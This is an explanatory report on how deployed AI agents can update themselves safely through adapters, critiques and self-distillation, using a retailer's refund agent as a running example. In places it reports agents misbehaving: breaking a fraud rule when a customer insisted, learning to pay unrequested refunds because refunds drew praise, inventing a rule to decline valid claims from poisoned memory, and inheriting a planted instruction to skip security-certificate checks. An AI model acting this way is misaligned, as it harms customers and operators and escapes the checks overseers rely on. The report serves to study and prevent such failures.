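# Safe self-improvement of deployed AI agents through constrained fine-tuning and critique

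## What does it mean for a deployed agent to improve itself?

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it use tools and carry out a task over several steps. Businesses use agents to write code, search records and answer customers. An ordinary agent behaves the same way until its developers release a new version. A self-improving agent is updated using the record of its own work (its conversations, tool calls and errors, and the complaints it provoked), and software does much of the updating.

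Self-improving agents usually still depend on people for part of the process. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) calls full autonomy "an aspirational goal rather than the current norm". *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 papers partly by how much of the improvement loop runs without people. Nearly all fell in a middle category, where software generates the signal that drives the improvement, while people audit the results and control deployment.

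### The parts that can change

A language model produces text by computing how probable each possible next word is, given the words so far. Its weights are the numbers that determine this computation, and a large model has billions of them. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, so the model by itself keeps nothing from one use to the next.

The harness is everything around the model that shapes what the agent does: written instructions, a memory, tools such as an order database or a payment system, and the control code that connects them. Chen and colleagues count a model as an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and memory, but not when someone calls it once. Since the harness consists of text and code, a person can read it, and an agent with the right permissions can edit it.

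Weights are harder to change. Developers do it by training the model further, which is called fine-tuning, usually in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model a situation and the right response, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make that response more probable. The algorithm reduces the cross-entropy, which for each word of the right response is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that word. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the task without a right response to copy, a scorer gives each attempt a reward, and the algorithm makes the better-scoring attempts more probable. Supervised fine-tuning therefore teaches the model whatever is in the example conversations, including mistakes, while reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior the scorer rewards, whether or not developers intended it.

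Retraining every weight of a large model takes a lot of computation and memory. *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, introduced a method that needs less of both because it freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. In the notation of *Train Small, Infer Large* (2025), a frozen matrix W₀ with m rows and n columns becomes W₀ + BA, where B is m × r, A is r × n, and r is much smaller than m or n. If m and n are both 4,096 and r is 16, training adjusts about 131,000 values instead of 16.8 million. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the method cut the number of trainable values by a factor of 10,000.

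Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that adapters performed about as well as full fine-tuning in a range of conditions, which the company says covers most training done after a model's initial large run. According to the company's *lora primer*, even very small adapters are enough for reinforcement learning. Documentation from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, notes that running the customised model means loading both the base model and the adapter, unless the developer has merged them. An operator who has kept them separate can therefore restore the old model by unloading the adapter, which is useful for an agent that changes often.

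*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes changes to the harness as faster and easier to reverse than training the weights, which costs more and alters the model's behaviour across tasks.

### What counts as a self-update

Agents often correct mistakes without improving. For example, an agent might look up an order, get an error because it mistyped the number, ask the customer again and succeed. The agent can make the same mistake in its next session. *PFAgent* (2026), a system for analysing electricity grids, has both a loop that fixes errors within a single session and a separate procedure that uses verified failures and user feedback to rewrite the agent's prompt rules for every future session. Only the rewritten rules are a self-update, meaning a lasting change to weights or harness made from evidence that the agent gathered or produced.

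Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, make the same distinction using the example of a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. A reminder to run the tests before one submission is a temporary adjustment, while a standing instruction to run them before every submission is a retained change. The standing instruction may also alter the experience the agent collects afterwards, which later changes will draw on. Even one sentence in a memory file counts as a retained change if the agent will read it and act on it in later cases, and nobody needs to train or release anything.

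Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, put the idea in a formula:

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

Here θ stands for everything about the agent that can change: its language model, memory, tools and workflow. (Elsewhere in machine learning, θ often means only the weights.) The trajectory τ is the record of one task, a sequence of situations and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. The feedback r may come from outside, as when a payment system rejects a transaction, or from the agent itself, as when it criticises its own work. The function f is the update procedure, and θ′ is the updated agent. Over a series of tasks the formula repeats, θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ), so each version of the agent generates the records that the procedure uses to make the next version.

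In this formulation, the designer looks for the f that maximises total utility, Σ u(τᵢ, rᵢ), where u usually measures task performance. The sum has no term for rules the agent must follow, so if breaking a rule raised measured performance, the optimal f would teach the agent to break it. The designer has to enforce rules separately, either by constraining the search for f or by checking θ′ before anyone uses it.

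The strictest check proposed so far is mathematical proof. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for rewrites, but only after proving that making the change now yields more expected utility than leaving the code as it is. The proof starts from axioms about the hardware, the environment, the utility function and the program itself. Schmidhuber acknowledged that the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove, however good. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, judged such proofs impossible in practice for most changes and used benchmark tests instead. Their coding agent, with its language model frozen, edited its own code over 80 rounds and went from solving 20.0% to 50.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of software repairs. The agent could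 not change the procedure that kept and selected versions. *Hyperagents* (2026) also made the procedure that proposes changes editable. All of today's working systems rely on empirical evidence instead of proof, and the Darwin Gödel Machine leaves open what sort of statistical evidence is an adequate substitute.

### A refund agent

*trajectory-judge* (2026) sets out written rules for an online retailer's customer-service agent. The agent must verify the customer's identity, look up the order, read the refund policy for the item and confirm eligibility before moving any money. If the customer is eligible, it must refund exactly the authorised amount. Otherwise, it must hand the case to a human. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) adds a rule against fraud: refunds must go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. An agent can break such rules even before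 it has updated itself. In the 2025 paper's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model at the time, broke the fraud rule when a customer insisted on a different account, although the rule was in its instructions.

Suppose the retailer wants the agent to resolve more requests, where "resolved" means that the agent closes the case without human help and in line with policy, by paying or by declining. Suppose also that it sets a compliance requirement: at most 1% of the requests the agent handles may end in an unauthorised refund, that is, money paid to the wrong person, for an ineligible item, in the wrong amount or to the wrong account. The 1% is an illustration. Written out, the retailer's problem is to

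maximise resolved(θ) subject to unauthorised(θ) ≤ 0.01.

Suppose the current version resolves 700 of every 1,000 requests and makes 6 unauthorised refunds. A candidate that resolves 760 but makes 14 unauthorised refunds performs better but fails the requirement. A candidate that resolves 730 and makes 7 meets it.

The two halves of the problem conflict, because paying customers is an easy way to please them, and the retailer's everyday signals (ratings, closed tickets) reward pleasing them. Shao and colleagues illustrate this with a service agent that learns to associate refunds with positive feedback and begins to offer refunds that nobody requested. The 1% cap would not catch every failure, either. *MemEvoBench* (2026), which tests how stored memories lead agents astray, includes a customer-service scenario in which an agent turns forum gossip about dishonest customers into a rule to decline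 every refund-only request from accounts with a return rate above 15%. That agent could stay well under the cap while turning away people with valid claims, so a ticket must count as resolved only if it was resolved correctly.

### One turn of the cycle

Pu and colleagues divide a self-update into diagnosis, proposal, evaluation and implementation. In a deployed agent, collecting cases comes before these stages and keeping a record comes after.

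Every request leaves a trace of messages, tool calls, tool results and the outcome. Ordinary code can check some of it, such as whether the amount paid equals the amount authorised. *AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) treats an agent as software with successive releases and runs such checks first, where they exist. A second language model then reads the trace and judges what code cannot, such as whether the agent explained a refusal properly.

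The diagnosis step uses critique, a judgement in words of what was wrong with an action and how it should have differed. In an airline conversation from *MemComposer* (2026), the agent offers a $100 travel certificate to a customer who cancelled because of a change of plan. The critique is that this violated policy and that the agent should have offered no certificate unless the case met the policy's criteria.

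Designers differ on whether the critic should diagnose failures or only describe them. Zhang's critic cannot see the agent's instructions or code and describes only symptoms, which scripts then count and sample for typical cases. In *AgentTune* (2026), a language model assigns each failure one of five root causes, including a wrong tool and incomplete reasoning. Naming a cause makes the next step easier, but a wrong diagnosis will presumably lead to the wrong repair.

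Suppose the refund agent's log shows forty customers whose parcels the courier lost. Policy entitles them to a refund, but the agent passed all forty cases to a human without opening the courier's tracking record. The critique identifies this omission. The proposal might then be a new instruction in the harness or a training run on corrected conversations. *AgentTune* uses training. It generates a corrected response, validates it by replaying the case, and turns it into a training example. It retrains only under certain conditions, such as when failures pass a threshold or a single cause accounts for most of them. *ANNEAL* (2026) leaves the weights unchanged. Instead, the language model fills in a form that permits only three kinds of edit: adding a precondition for an action, refining the action's expected effect, or updating a tool's description.

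A form like that already limits what anyone can propose. If the proposal is a training run, the training objective can add constraints by penalising unauthorised refunds or departure from the approved model. Constraints apply again when the proposed change is tested.

The first draft of the new instruction might read, "If a customer reports a missing parcel, refund in full." It would clear all forty cases, but it would also refund customers who had signed for their parcels, another scenario in *MemEvoBench*. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, found this pattern when they let an agent write free-form lessons into its memory. The lessons often helped on similar tasks but did harm on tasks that only looked similar, and broad lessons did more harm than specific ones. They propose applying each lesson temporarily and testing it on three groups of cases: some that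 it should help, some chosen to show whether it applies too broadly, and some from the archive that the agent already handles well. For the refund agent, these would be lost parcels, parcels with a signature, and routine returns. The draft would fail on the parcels with a signature. A version that adds "and the courier's record shows no delivery" may pass, and the method allows one such narrowing before it rejects a lesson.

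If the candidate θ′ passes the admission gate, then θᵢ₊₁ = θ′; otherwise, θᵢ₊₁ = θᵢ and the agent continues unchanged. Tang and colleagues also keep failed lessons out of the agent's searchable memory, so that the agent cannot retrieve a rejected idea later. Zhang pays particular attention to regressions, the cases that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. A candidate that fixes forty cases and breaks fifteen raises the average but leaves fifteen customers worse off.

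Deployment can be gradual and reversible. *ANNEAL* includes canary testing, a limited trial before the change becomes permanent, and *AgentTune* automatically backs up the old adapter so that it can be restored. *Pioneer Agent* (2026), which retrains small deployed models on their own failures, rolls back automatically when a new version regresses. The last step in the cycle is keeping a record. Zhang saves every diagnostic script, every proposed edit, the critic's output and the list of cases whose results changed. Tang and colleagues store each admitted lesson with the cases that tested it, keep counting its violations, and stop using it if there are too many.

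### What "safe" has to cover

An update can go wrong in several largely unrelated ways, so a single score is not enough to determine whether it is safe.

An agent has improved only if it does its job better. The refund agent's figures may improve even if the agent has not, because January's customers bring simpler cases than December's or because the model that grades the conversations has started giving higher scores for the same quality of work. Pu and colleagues cite research in which acceptance scores rose while correctness, measured outside the self-improvement loop, fell.

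The agent has to meet the requirements after every update, because passing at launch is weak evidence that the tenth version will pass. For the refund agent, this means measuring the 1% again each time and also testing rules unrelated to the proposed change, since Shao and colleagues found that self-training can erode safe behaviour that nobody meant to change.

The agent's behaviour has to stay predictable, because staff who take over escalated cases and customers who compare their experiences rely on similar requests getting similar answers from week to week. Two updates may each pass their own test and still cause problems together, for example if one relaxes the evidence the agent asks for and the other raises the sum it can pay without approval.

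People also have to be able to trace a change and reverse it. Reversal is harder than restoring a file, because unloading an adapter does not recover the refunds the agent paid while using it, and any later version trained on conversations from that period may have the same fault. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on the Hyperagents system in which contaminated test tasks led the system to write a standing instruction to skip checking websites' security certificates. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tests.

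## How does a critique become a lasting change in behaviour?

According to the critique, the refund agent handed forty lost-parcel cases to staff without opening the courier's tracking record. The critique does not change the agent's behaviour by itself. An operator can show it to the model before the next case, or train the model until it behaves as though it had read the critique.

### Where the early methods put the critique

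*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses one language model as both writer and critic. The model writes an answer, criticises it in writing, and rewrites it with the criticism in its prompt, and it can repeat this cycle several times. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to agents that try a task more than once. After a failure, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong, and the harness stores it in a memory that the model reads on its next attempt.

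Neither method changes the model's weights. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* that only the context changes from one attempt to the next. Self-Refine's criticism therefore has no effect once the conversation is over. A Reflexion note lasts as long as the harness stores it and retrieves it in the right cases, which may be enough for some agents.

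*Constitutional AI* (2022), by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, appeared a few months before both and, unlike them, changed the model's weights. The researchers gave a model requests designed to provoke harmful answers, then asked it to criticise each answer against a written principle and revise it, sometimes several times with different principles. They then fine-tuned the model on the original requests paired with the revised answers. Because these answers did not include the critiques or principles, the model learned to give the revised kind of answer straight away. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of answers using the principles, and its preferences supplied the reward for reinforcement learning.

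The retailer could copy the first stage by writing down a principle ("check the courier's record before deciding on a missing parcel"), having the model criticise and rewrite the forty conversations, and fine-tuning on the rewritten versions. Newer methods are designed to get more out of each critique than a corrected example for the model to imitate.

### Why words can teach more than a score

Most reinforcement learning for language models gives each attempt a single number. One widely used method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group average. In a simple version, attempt i receives the advantage

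Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)

where r is the reward and G is the number of attempts. The algorithm then adjusts the probability of the attempt's tokens, which are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. A positive advantage makes them more probable, and a negative one makes them less probable.

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. Suppose the refund agent apologises, verifies the customer's identity, looks up the order and then wrongly hands the case over. A low score counts against the apology and the identity check as much as against the handover. Good attempts also contain apologies and identity checks, so these errors cancel out over many attempts. But a deployed agent usually gets only one attempt at each customer's case.

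If every attempt in the group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the scores. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, give the probability of such a tie for pass-or-fail attempts as pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, where p is the chance that one attempt passes and G is the number of attempts. For a task that the model gets right 5% of the time, eight attempts end in a tie about two times in three, nearly always because all eight failed.

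A critique can identify which step was wrong and what should replace it. For example, the critique "Open the tracking record before handing over" gives the agent no reason to change other behaviour, such as apologising, and it is useful even if the agent has never handled such a case correctly. To test whether this extra content matters, Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a bare statement that the previous answer was correct or incorrect. With the rest of their training method unchanged, the full critiques produced better results on both logic puzzles and mathematics. However, critics make mistakes, and the extra content is an advantage only if it is right.

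### Training a model to write critiques

One way to use critiques is to make them the text that the model learns to produce. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, started with 50,000 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and existing answers of mixed quality. A stronger model, GPT-4o, wrote a critique of each answer. The researchers then fine-tuned a smaller model to produce the critique c when given the question x and the answer y, adjusting the weights θ to maximise

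log P(c | x, y; θ).

After training, the model answers questions directly and doesn't write critiques at all.

Training a model to critique answers also improved its own answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with seven billion weights, averaged 37.8% on six mathematics benchmarks before training. Fine-tuning it to imitate GPT-4o's answers to the same questions raised this to 50.4%, and fine-tuning it on GPT-4o's critiques raised it to 57.1%. Shorter critiques still gave 55.2%, which suggests that the advantage didn't come only from critiques tending to be longer than answers. Critiques from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, gave 52.0%.

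The method is less obviously suited to the refund agent, because the model learns to criticise actions and the operator has to hope that better judgement leads to better actions. This worked in mathematics, and the trained model also scored higher on tests of following general instructions, but the study didn't test tool use or compliance with a company's policy. Adding demonstrations of the right behaviour lowered the model's average score. It fell from 57.1% to 54.8% when Wang, Yue and Chen mixed in 50,000 worked solutions from another dataset, and to 51.6% when they trained on those solutions afterwards.

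It is also doubtful whether this counts as self-improvement, since the critiques came from a stronger model. When the researchers had a model criticise and refine its own answers, it did worse than when it answered directly. It sometimes missed errors or found fault with correct solutions.

### Reinforcement learning with text feedback

A model that can use a critique may still need one every time. Song and colleagues found this when they used ordinary reinforcement learning on two-turn conversations, in which the model answers, receives a critique and tries again. The second answers improved, but the first answers were usually little better than after training without critiques. For the refund agent, the first answer matters most, because the agent may already have paid the wrong person by the time a customer complains.

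Their first solution uses the revised answer to train the model's response to the original question:

1. The model writes an answer y₀ to a prompt x₀.
2. A critic supplies a critique c₀.
3. The model writes a revised answer y₁, with its first answer and the critique in the prompt.
4. A scorer rewards the revised answer.
5. The algorithm adjusts the probability of producing y₁ from x₀ alone, without the critique.

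The size of the adjustment in the last step depends on the advantage

A = R(x₀, y₁) − b

where R is the reward for the revised answer and b is the average reward of the first answers. The choice of b is important. Suppose two of eight first answers are correct, and the critiques are so helpful that all eight revisions are correct. If the algorithm compared the revisions with each other, it would find no difference and learn nothing. Compared with the first answers, whose average is 0.25, each revision has an advantage of 0.75.

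The model writes its revised answers with a critique in the prompt, but it is trained on the prompt without the critique. In theory, the algorithm can correct for this mismatch by weighting each answer by its probability without the critique divided by its probability with it. But this weight is a product of one ratio per token, so it can become extreme. If each token of a 200-token answer is 10% less probable without the critique, the weight is less than one billionth. Song and colleagues dropped the correction, which introduced some bias, and found that training became more stable and gave better results.

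Their other method keeps the usual reward and also trains the model to predict the critique. This resembles critique fine-tuning, except that the critiques are of the model's own answers and reinforcement learning continues at the same time. The trained model can also critique its own answers when no critic is available, though the benefit levelled off after a few rounds.

The largest gains were on puzzles. On Knights and Knaves, in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct initially solved 5.8% of puzzles on the first try. Reinforcement learning with scores alone raised this to 37.3%, training on revised answers to 80.2%, and training to predict critiques to 88.0%. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the critiques added much less: the same four figures, using one of two training sets, were 37.6%, 52.6%, 54.8% and 56.7%. In all of these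 experiments, the critic had 235 billion weights and the learner had eight billion. A small model can therefore learn from a much larger model's critiques, but an agent that has only its own comments or its customers' may learn less.

### Self-distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, to match the probabilities of another, the teacher. Usually the teacher is a stronger model. Hübotter and colleagues use the same model in both roles and give the teacher one advantage, which is that its prompt contains the feedback. They call the method self-distillation policy optimisation, or SDPO. It goes as follows:

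1. The model writes an answer y to a question x.
2. The environment returns feedback f, such as an error message from a program or a comment from a judge.
3. The same model, now with f in its prompt, goes through the answer it already wrote and computes how probable each possible token would have been at each position. It does not write a new answer.
4. The algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model's probabilities without the feedback move towards its probabilities with the feedback.

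In one of their examples, the researchers asked a model for a program that lists the numbers from 1 to n, and it wrote one that included n. The feedback was "Don't include n." When the model recomputed the probabilities of the program's tokens with this feedback in the prompt, most were about as probable as before. The changes were concentrated in the part of the program that sets the end of the list, although the feedback contained no corrected code.

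The measure of distance is the KL divergence. For two sets of probabilities p and q over the same options, it is Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when they are identical and grows as they move apart. SDPO adds up the divergence over the positions t in the answer:

L(θ) = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π(· | x, f, y₍<t₎) )

Here π(· | …) is the model's probabilities for the next token given what follows the bar, and y₍<t₎ is the answer before position t. The algorithm holds the teacher's probabilities fixed in each step, because otherwise it could reduce the distance by making the teacher ignore the feedback. Each possible token has its own advantage, log(probability with feedback / probability without it), whereas GRPO uses one advantage for the whole answer.

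On recent competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench, GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's score from 27.9% to 41.2%, while SDPO raised it to 48.8%. To find out why SDPO did better, Hübotter and colleagues averaged its advantages into one number per answer. This version still outperformed GRPO, so the content of the feedback helped even when every part of an answer got the same advantage. Restoring the separate advantages improved the score further. The type of feedback also mattered. Error messages alone gave 39.9%, one of the model's own correct solutions gave 42.6%, and the two together gave 48.3% in a somewhat shorter training run. Adding the failed attempt to the teacher's prompt lowered this to 44.5%, because the teacher's output then stayed too close to that attempt.

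They also compared training feedback into the weights with keeping it in the prompt, as the early methods did. On nine very hard programming problems, a model made repeated attempts and received feedback after each one. When the feedback stayed in the prompt, the model found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 35.6% of cases. When SDPO trained the model on the feedback as it went along, it found one in 53.2%. The prompt filled up after about a thousand attempts and the harness had to discard the oldest feedback, which may explain part of the difference. A refund agent with only a few dozen critiques would not fill its prompt.

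The evidence is weaker for agents. The same study included a tool-use task in which the model had to turn a request into the correct tool call. After five hours of training, SDPO was barely ahead of GRPO with one model (68.5% against 67.7%) and behind it with another (62.1% against 65.0%). The task returned only scores, so SDPO had to use successful attempts as feedback. It may do better with real critiques. Hübotter and colleagues list tests on agents as future work.

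SDPO also depends on a model that is good at using feedback. It did worse than GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, presumably because a weak model is a poor teacher even with feedback. Training can become unstable because the teacher changes along with the student. When the teacher was not restrained, training eventually collapsed, and the best accuracy was 36.1%. Accuracy reached 48.8% with a teacher frozen at its starting point and about 50% with one that changed slowly.

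Training slightly weakened other abilities. Average scores on unrelated tests fell from 43.5% to 42.4% after SDPO and to 41.8% after GRPO. They fell furthest, to 41.4%, after fine-tuning on corrected answers, the closest of these methods to the first stage of Constitutional AI.

Song and colleagues train on revised answers and score each revision, so the scorer can penalise a bad revision that results from a bad critique. Basic SDPO lacks this check, which matters for safety. It trains the model to favour whatever the feedback made more probable, and the only protection against false feedback is that the model might not act on it.

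### One refund case, worked through

In one of the forty lost-parcel cases, the agent apologised, verified the customer, looked up the order, and then called the tool that hands the case to staff. The critique is, "Open the courier's tracking record before deciding what to do about a missing parcel." Suppose the agent has only four possible actions after looking up the order, and each action's name is a single token. All the probabilities in this example are invented.

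| Next action | Without the critique | With the critique | Log ratio | After 1 step | After 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over to staff | 0.70 | 0.10 | −1.95 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Open the tracking record | 0.15 | 0.80 | +1.67 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Refund now | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.69 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Ask another question | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The log ratio is the token's advantage. For the handover it is ln(0.10/0.70) = −1.95. The last two columns show the agent's probabilities after training, without the critique. They assume a fixed teacher and plain gradient descent steps of size 1 on the raw scores from which the model computes these four probabilities.

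After four steps, opening the tracking record is the most likely action, even though the prompt no longer mentions it. The rest of the conversation hardly changes. If the word "sorry" had a probability of 0.62 without the critique and 0.61 with it, its log ratio would be only −0.02. GRPO would have given the apology and the handover the same negative advantage.

In the "refund now" row, the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.13 before it falls, even though the critique makes an immediate refund less likely. The handover loses a lot of probability in the first step, and the other actions share it. The average log ratio, weighted by the agent's current probabilities, is −1.18, and any action with a higher ratio gains, including the refund at −0.69. If an operator stopped training after one step, the agent would be slightly more likely to pay without checking, even though the critique was correct.

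Real training is more complicated. An action's name usually takes several tokens, and training the agent on lost parcels can also change how it handles parcels that customers signed for. Hübotter and colleagues got more stable results with a symmetric measure of distance than with the KL divergence.

### Learning from users' replies

User corrections are almost as easy to obtain as the error messages that programs produce automatically. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) applies self-distillation to real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, using the user's next message as feedback. If a user replies that the answer ignored an instruction, the model recomputes the probabilities of its earlier answer with that reply in the prompt, and training moves the model towards these new probabilities. Models trained this way improved on standard tests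 of alignment and instruction-following without getting worse at other tasks.

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns critiques into lasting changes in behaviour while the agent is in use. The agent is OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. A server runs the assistant's model, and each user's software sends requests to it. After each of the agent's actions, the system sends what happens next, such as a user's reply or a tool's output, to a judge. The judge is another language model, which runs separately so that users don't have to wait for it.

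The judge votes +1, −1 or 0 on the action. It is instructed to vote +1 if the user moves on or says thanks, or if a tool returns a result without an error. It is to vote −1 if the user asks for a correction or repeats or rephrases the request, or if the action causes an error, and 0 if the case is ambiguous. The system can collect several votes and take the majority.

The judge also decides whether the reply contains information that could have improved the action. If it does, as in "You should have checked the file first" but not "Thanks, looks good", the judge turns the reply into a hint of one to three sentences. The system adds the hint to the original prompt and recomputes the probabilities of the agent's response. These new probabilities serve as the teacher, as in SDPO.

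Votes are available for most actions but contain little information, while hints contain more and are rarer. The system therefore combines them in one loss:

L = w₁ · L_vote + w₂ · L_hint

L_vote is a GRPO-style loss. A live user's request gets only one response, so there is no group to compare it with. The vote serves as the advantage instead. L_hint is the distillation loss, which is zero when there is no hint. Both losses have a default weight of 1.

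A hint can be so different from what the agent would normally do that training on it becomes unstable. One of the system's two defences against this is to choose among three candidate hints written by the judge. For each candidate, the system compares the four most probable tokens at each position in the response with and without the hint, and counts how many appear in both lists. It uses the hint with the largest total across all positions. In tests with a larger model, Qwen3-32B, the agent learned users' preferences in an average of 12.5 sessions with hints chosen this way, 16.1 with hints chosen at random, and 15.8 with votes alone.

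Overlap measures how compatible a hint is with the agent's current behaviour, not whether the hint is correct. A hint that changed nothing would score perfectly. If one of the three candidate hints asked the refund agent to do something that policy requires but the agent almost never does, the selection rule could penalise that hint.

The other defence is clipping, which limits how much a single token can influence the update. For each of the likely tokens v, the system computes

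Δᵥ = clip( log P(v | with hint) − log P(v | without hint), −C, +C )

and multiplies it by the token's current probability relative to the other likely tokens. C is 1 in the experiments with personal assistants. In the refund example, clipping would change the log ratios of −1.95 and +1.67 to −1 and +1 and leave the −0.69 alone. A further clip, standard in reinforcement learning, removes the incentive to push a token's probability much beyond a set range in one update. In a tool-using mathematics task, half of the responses eventually ran into the length limit when the researchers left out the clipping of log ratios, compared with a fifth when they included it.

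### How well OpenClaw-RL worked

In the main experiment, the language model Qwen3-32B simulated three users, a pupil doing homework, a teaching assistant grading it and a schoolteacher commenting on it. The tasks came from a set of school mathematics problems. Each user had a preference that the opening message didn't reveal. The pupil wanted answers that didn't look AI-generated, without bold text or numbered lists. The teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and the schoolteacher wanted warm phrases such as "well done!". The AI assistant used a small model with four billion weights, and the same model acted as the judge. The system trained the assistant's model after every 16 samples it collected.

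Wang, Chen and colleagues counted how many sessions passed before the model's first response satisfied the user three times in a row. They compared their full method with each of its two halves and with two systems that don't change the model's weights: Mem0, which gives agents a long-term memory, and Cognee, which organises information in a knowledge graph. They averaged the results over five trials.

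| Training arrangement | Votes and hints | Votes only | Hints only | Mem0 | Cognee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three users sharing one model | 10.3 | 14.1 | 29.7 | 14.5 | 14.9 |
| A separate model for each user | 15.0 | 21.1 | 29.4 | 15.1 | 15.1 |

Combining votes and hints clearly worked better than using either alone. The comparison with memory is less clear. Training was faster than memory when the three users shared a model, but with separate models the methods were nearly tied, and for the pupil Mem0 needed 13.4 sessions against 19.2 for training. The researchers suggest that the three users' goals are related, so training for one helps with the others. They also note that memory takes up space in every prompt, while trained weights don't.

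A retailer's agent resembles the shared arrangement, since all customers use the same model. But the experiment measured how fast an agent learns to satisfy preferences that simple features of the text reveal, whereas the refund agent has to follow rules that customers may dislike. The loss doesn't distinguish preferences the agent should satisfy from those it shouldn't. For example, the shared model learned to give the pupil homework help designed not to look like AI, which a school might well object to, about as quickly (11.6 sessions) as it learned the schoolteacher's warm tone (11.4).

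The judge's instructions would favour pleasing customers over following policy if a retailer used them unchanged for refunds. If the agent paid an ineligible customer, the judge would give +1 for the error-free payment and +1 for the customer's thanks. If the agent correctly refused, the customer might reply, "You should have just refunded me." The judge would score that reply −1 and could turn it into a hint to pay sooner. The retailer would at least have to give the judge the refund policy and the order record, and make both override the customer's reaction.

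Wang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that misleading corrections or malicious instructions from users could corrupt the model, and they call for stronger filtering of the training data. Filtering would have to catch bad feedback before training, because the published algorithm sends the updated weights to the live server after each round without testing them first. The researchers also warn that a model trained on personal use may encode private information.

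## When is the critique itself wrong?

To filter out bad feedback, an operator must tell wrong critiques from right ones, which depends largely on what the critic could have known. Suppose the refund agent has declined a claim for a missing parcel, and four critics assess the decision.

The agent can reread the conversation and its own tool calls, but if it never opened the courier's record, rereading won't reveal where the parcel is. Another model acting as a judge usually reads the same transcript, perhaps with the refund policy beside it, so it may catch a misread rule but has no more information about the parcel. The customer knows whether the parcel came, but may not know the policy and would prefer a refund. Outside checks, such as the courier's delivery scan and the payment ledger, don't depend on anyone's opinion of the conversation, but they don't show whether the agent explained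 its refusal clearly.

The survey *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* ranks such signals from formal verifiers, which check results by logical rules, down to a model's assessment of its own work. It observes that systems with stronger signals have shown stronger self-improvement. The ranking is a sensible default, although outside checks are wrong more often than one might expect.

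### Can an agent correct itself?

Early reports of self-correction were encouraging, partly because of how researchers ran the tests. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review the answer, and then answer again. GPT-3.5 initially solved 75.9% of 1,319 school mathematics problems. When the researchers used the answer key to stop the process as soon as an answer was right, accuracy rose to 84.3%. This procedure revises only wrong answers, so it can't turn a right answer into a wrong one. Without the key, accuracy fell from the initial 75.9% to 74.7% after two rounds of review. According to Huang and colleagues, the gains reported for Reflexion relied on answer keys in this way.

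"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" reports a different problem with Self-Refine. In one writing task, the feedback prompt spelled out requirements that the original prompt had left vague. With those requirements in the original prompt, the first answers scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1. A retailer could make the same mistake by crediting a critique with an improvement that one clearer instruction would have produced.

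Newer results are more favourable to self-correction. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on six benchmarks, again without outside feedback. The largest gains came on satisfiability problems, in which the model must choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula holds. Such an assignment is hard to find but easy to check. The table gives some results from 2023, measured after two rounds of review, and some from 2026.

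| Year | Model | Task | First answer correct | Correct after self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | Common-sense questions | 75.8% | 41.8% |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | School mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% |
| 2026 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Satisfiability | 75.6% | 93.6% |
| 2026 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Multiple-choice reasoning | 35.0% | 34.5% |
| 2026 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Expert-level questions | 13.5% | 20.0% |

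The averages hide many changes to individual answers. On the multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. On satisfiability problems, no model changed more than 2.1% from right to wrong. In the reasoning benchmark, self-review helped more on question types whose answers were easier to verify, though Stav and colleagues used language models to rate how verifiable each type was.

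The comparison of each revised answer with a single first answer also leaves open whether the extra computation would have been more useful elsewhere. In the 2023 study, three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds scored 83.0% on school mathematics. Taking the most common of nine independent answers required the same number of responses and scored 88.2%.

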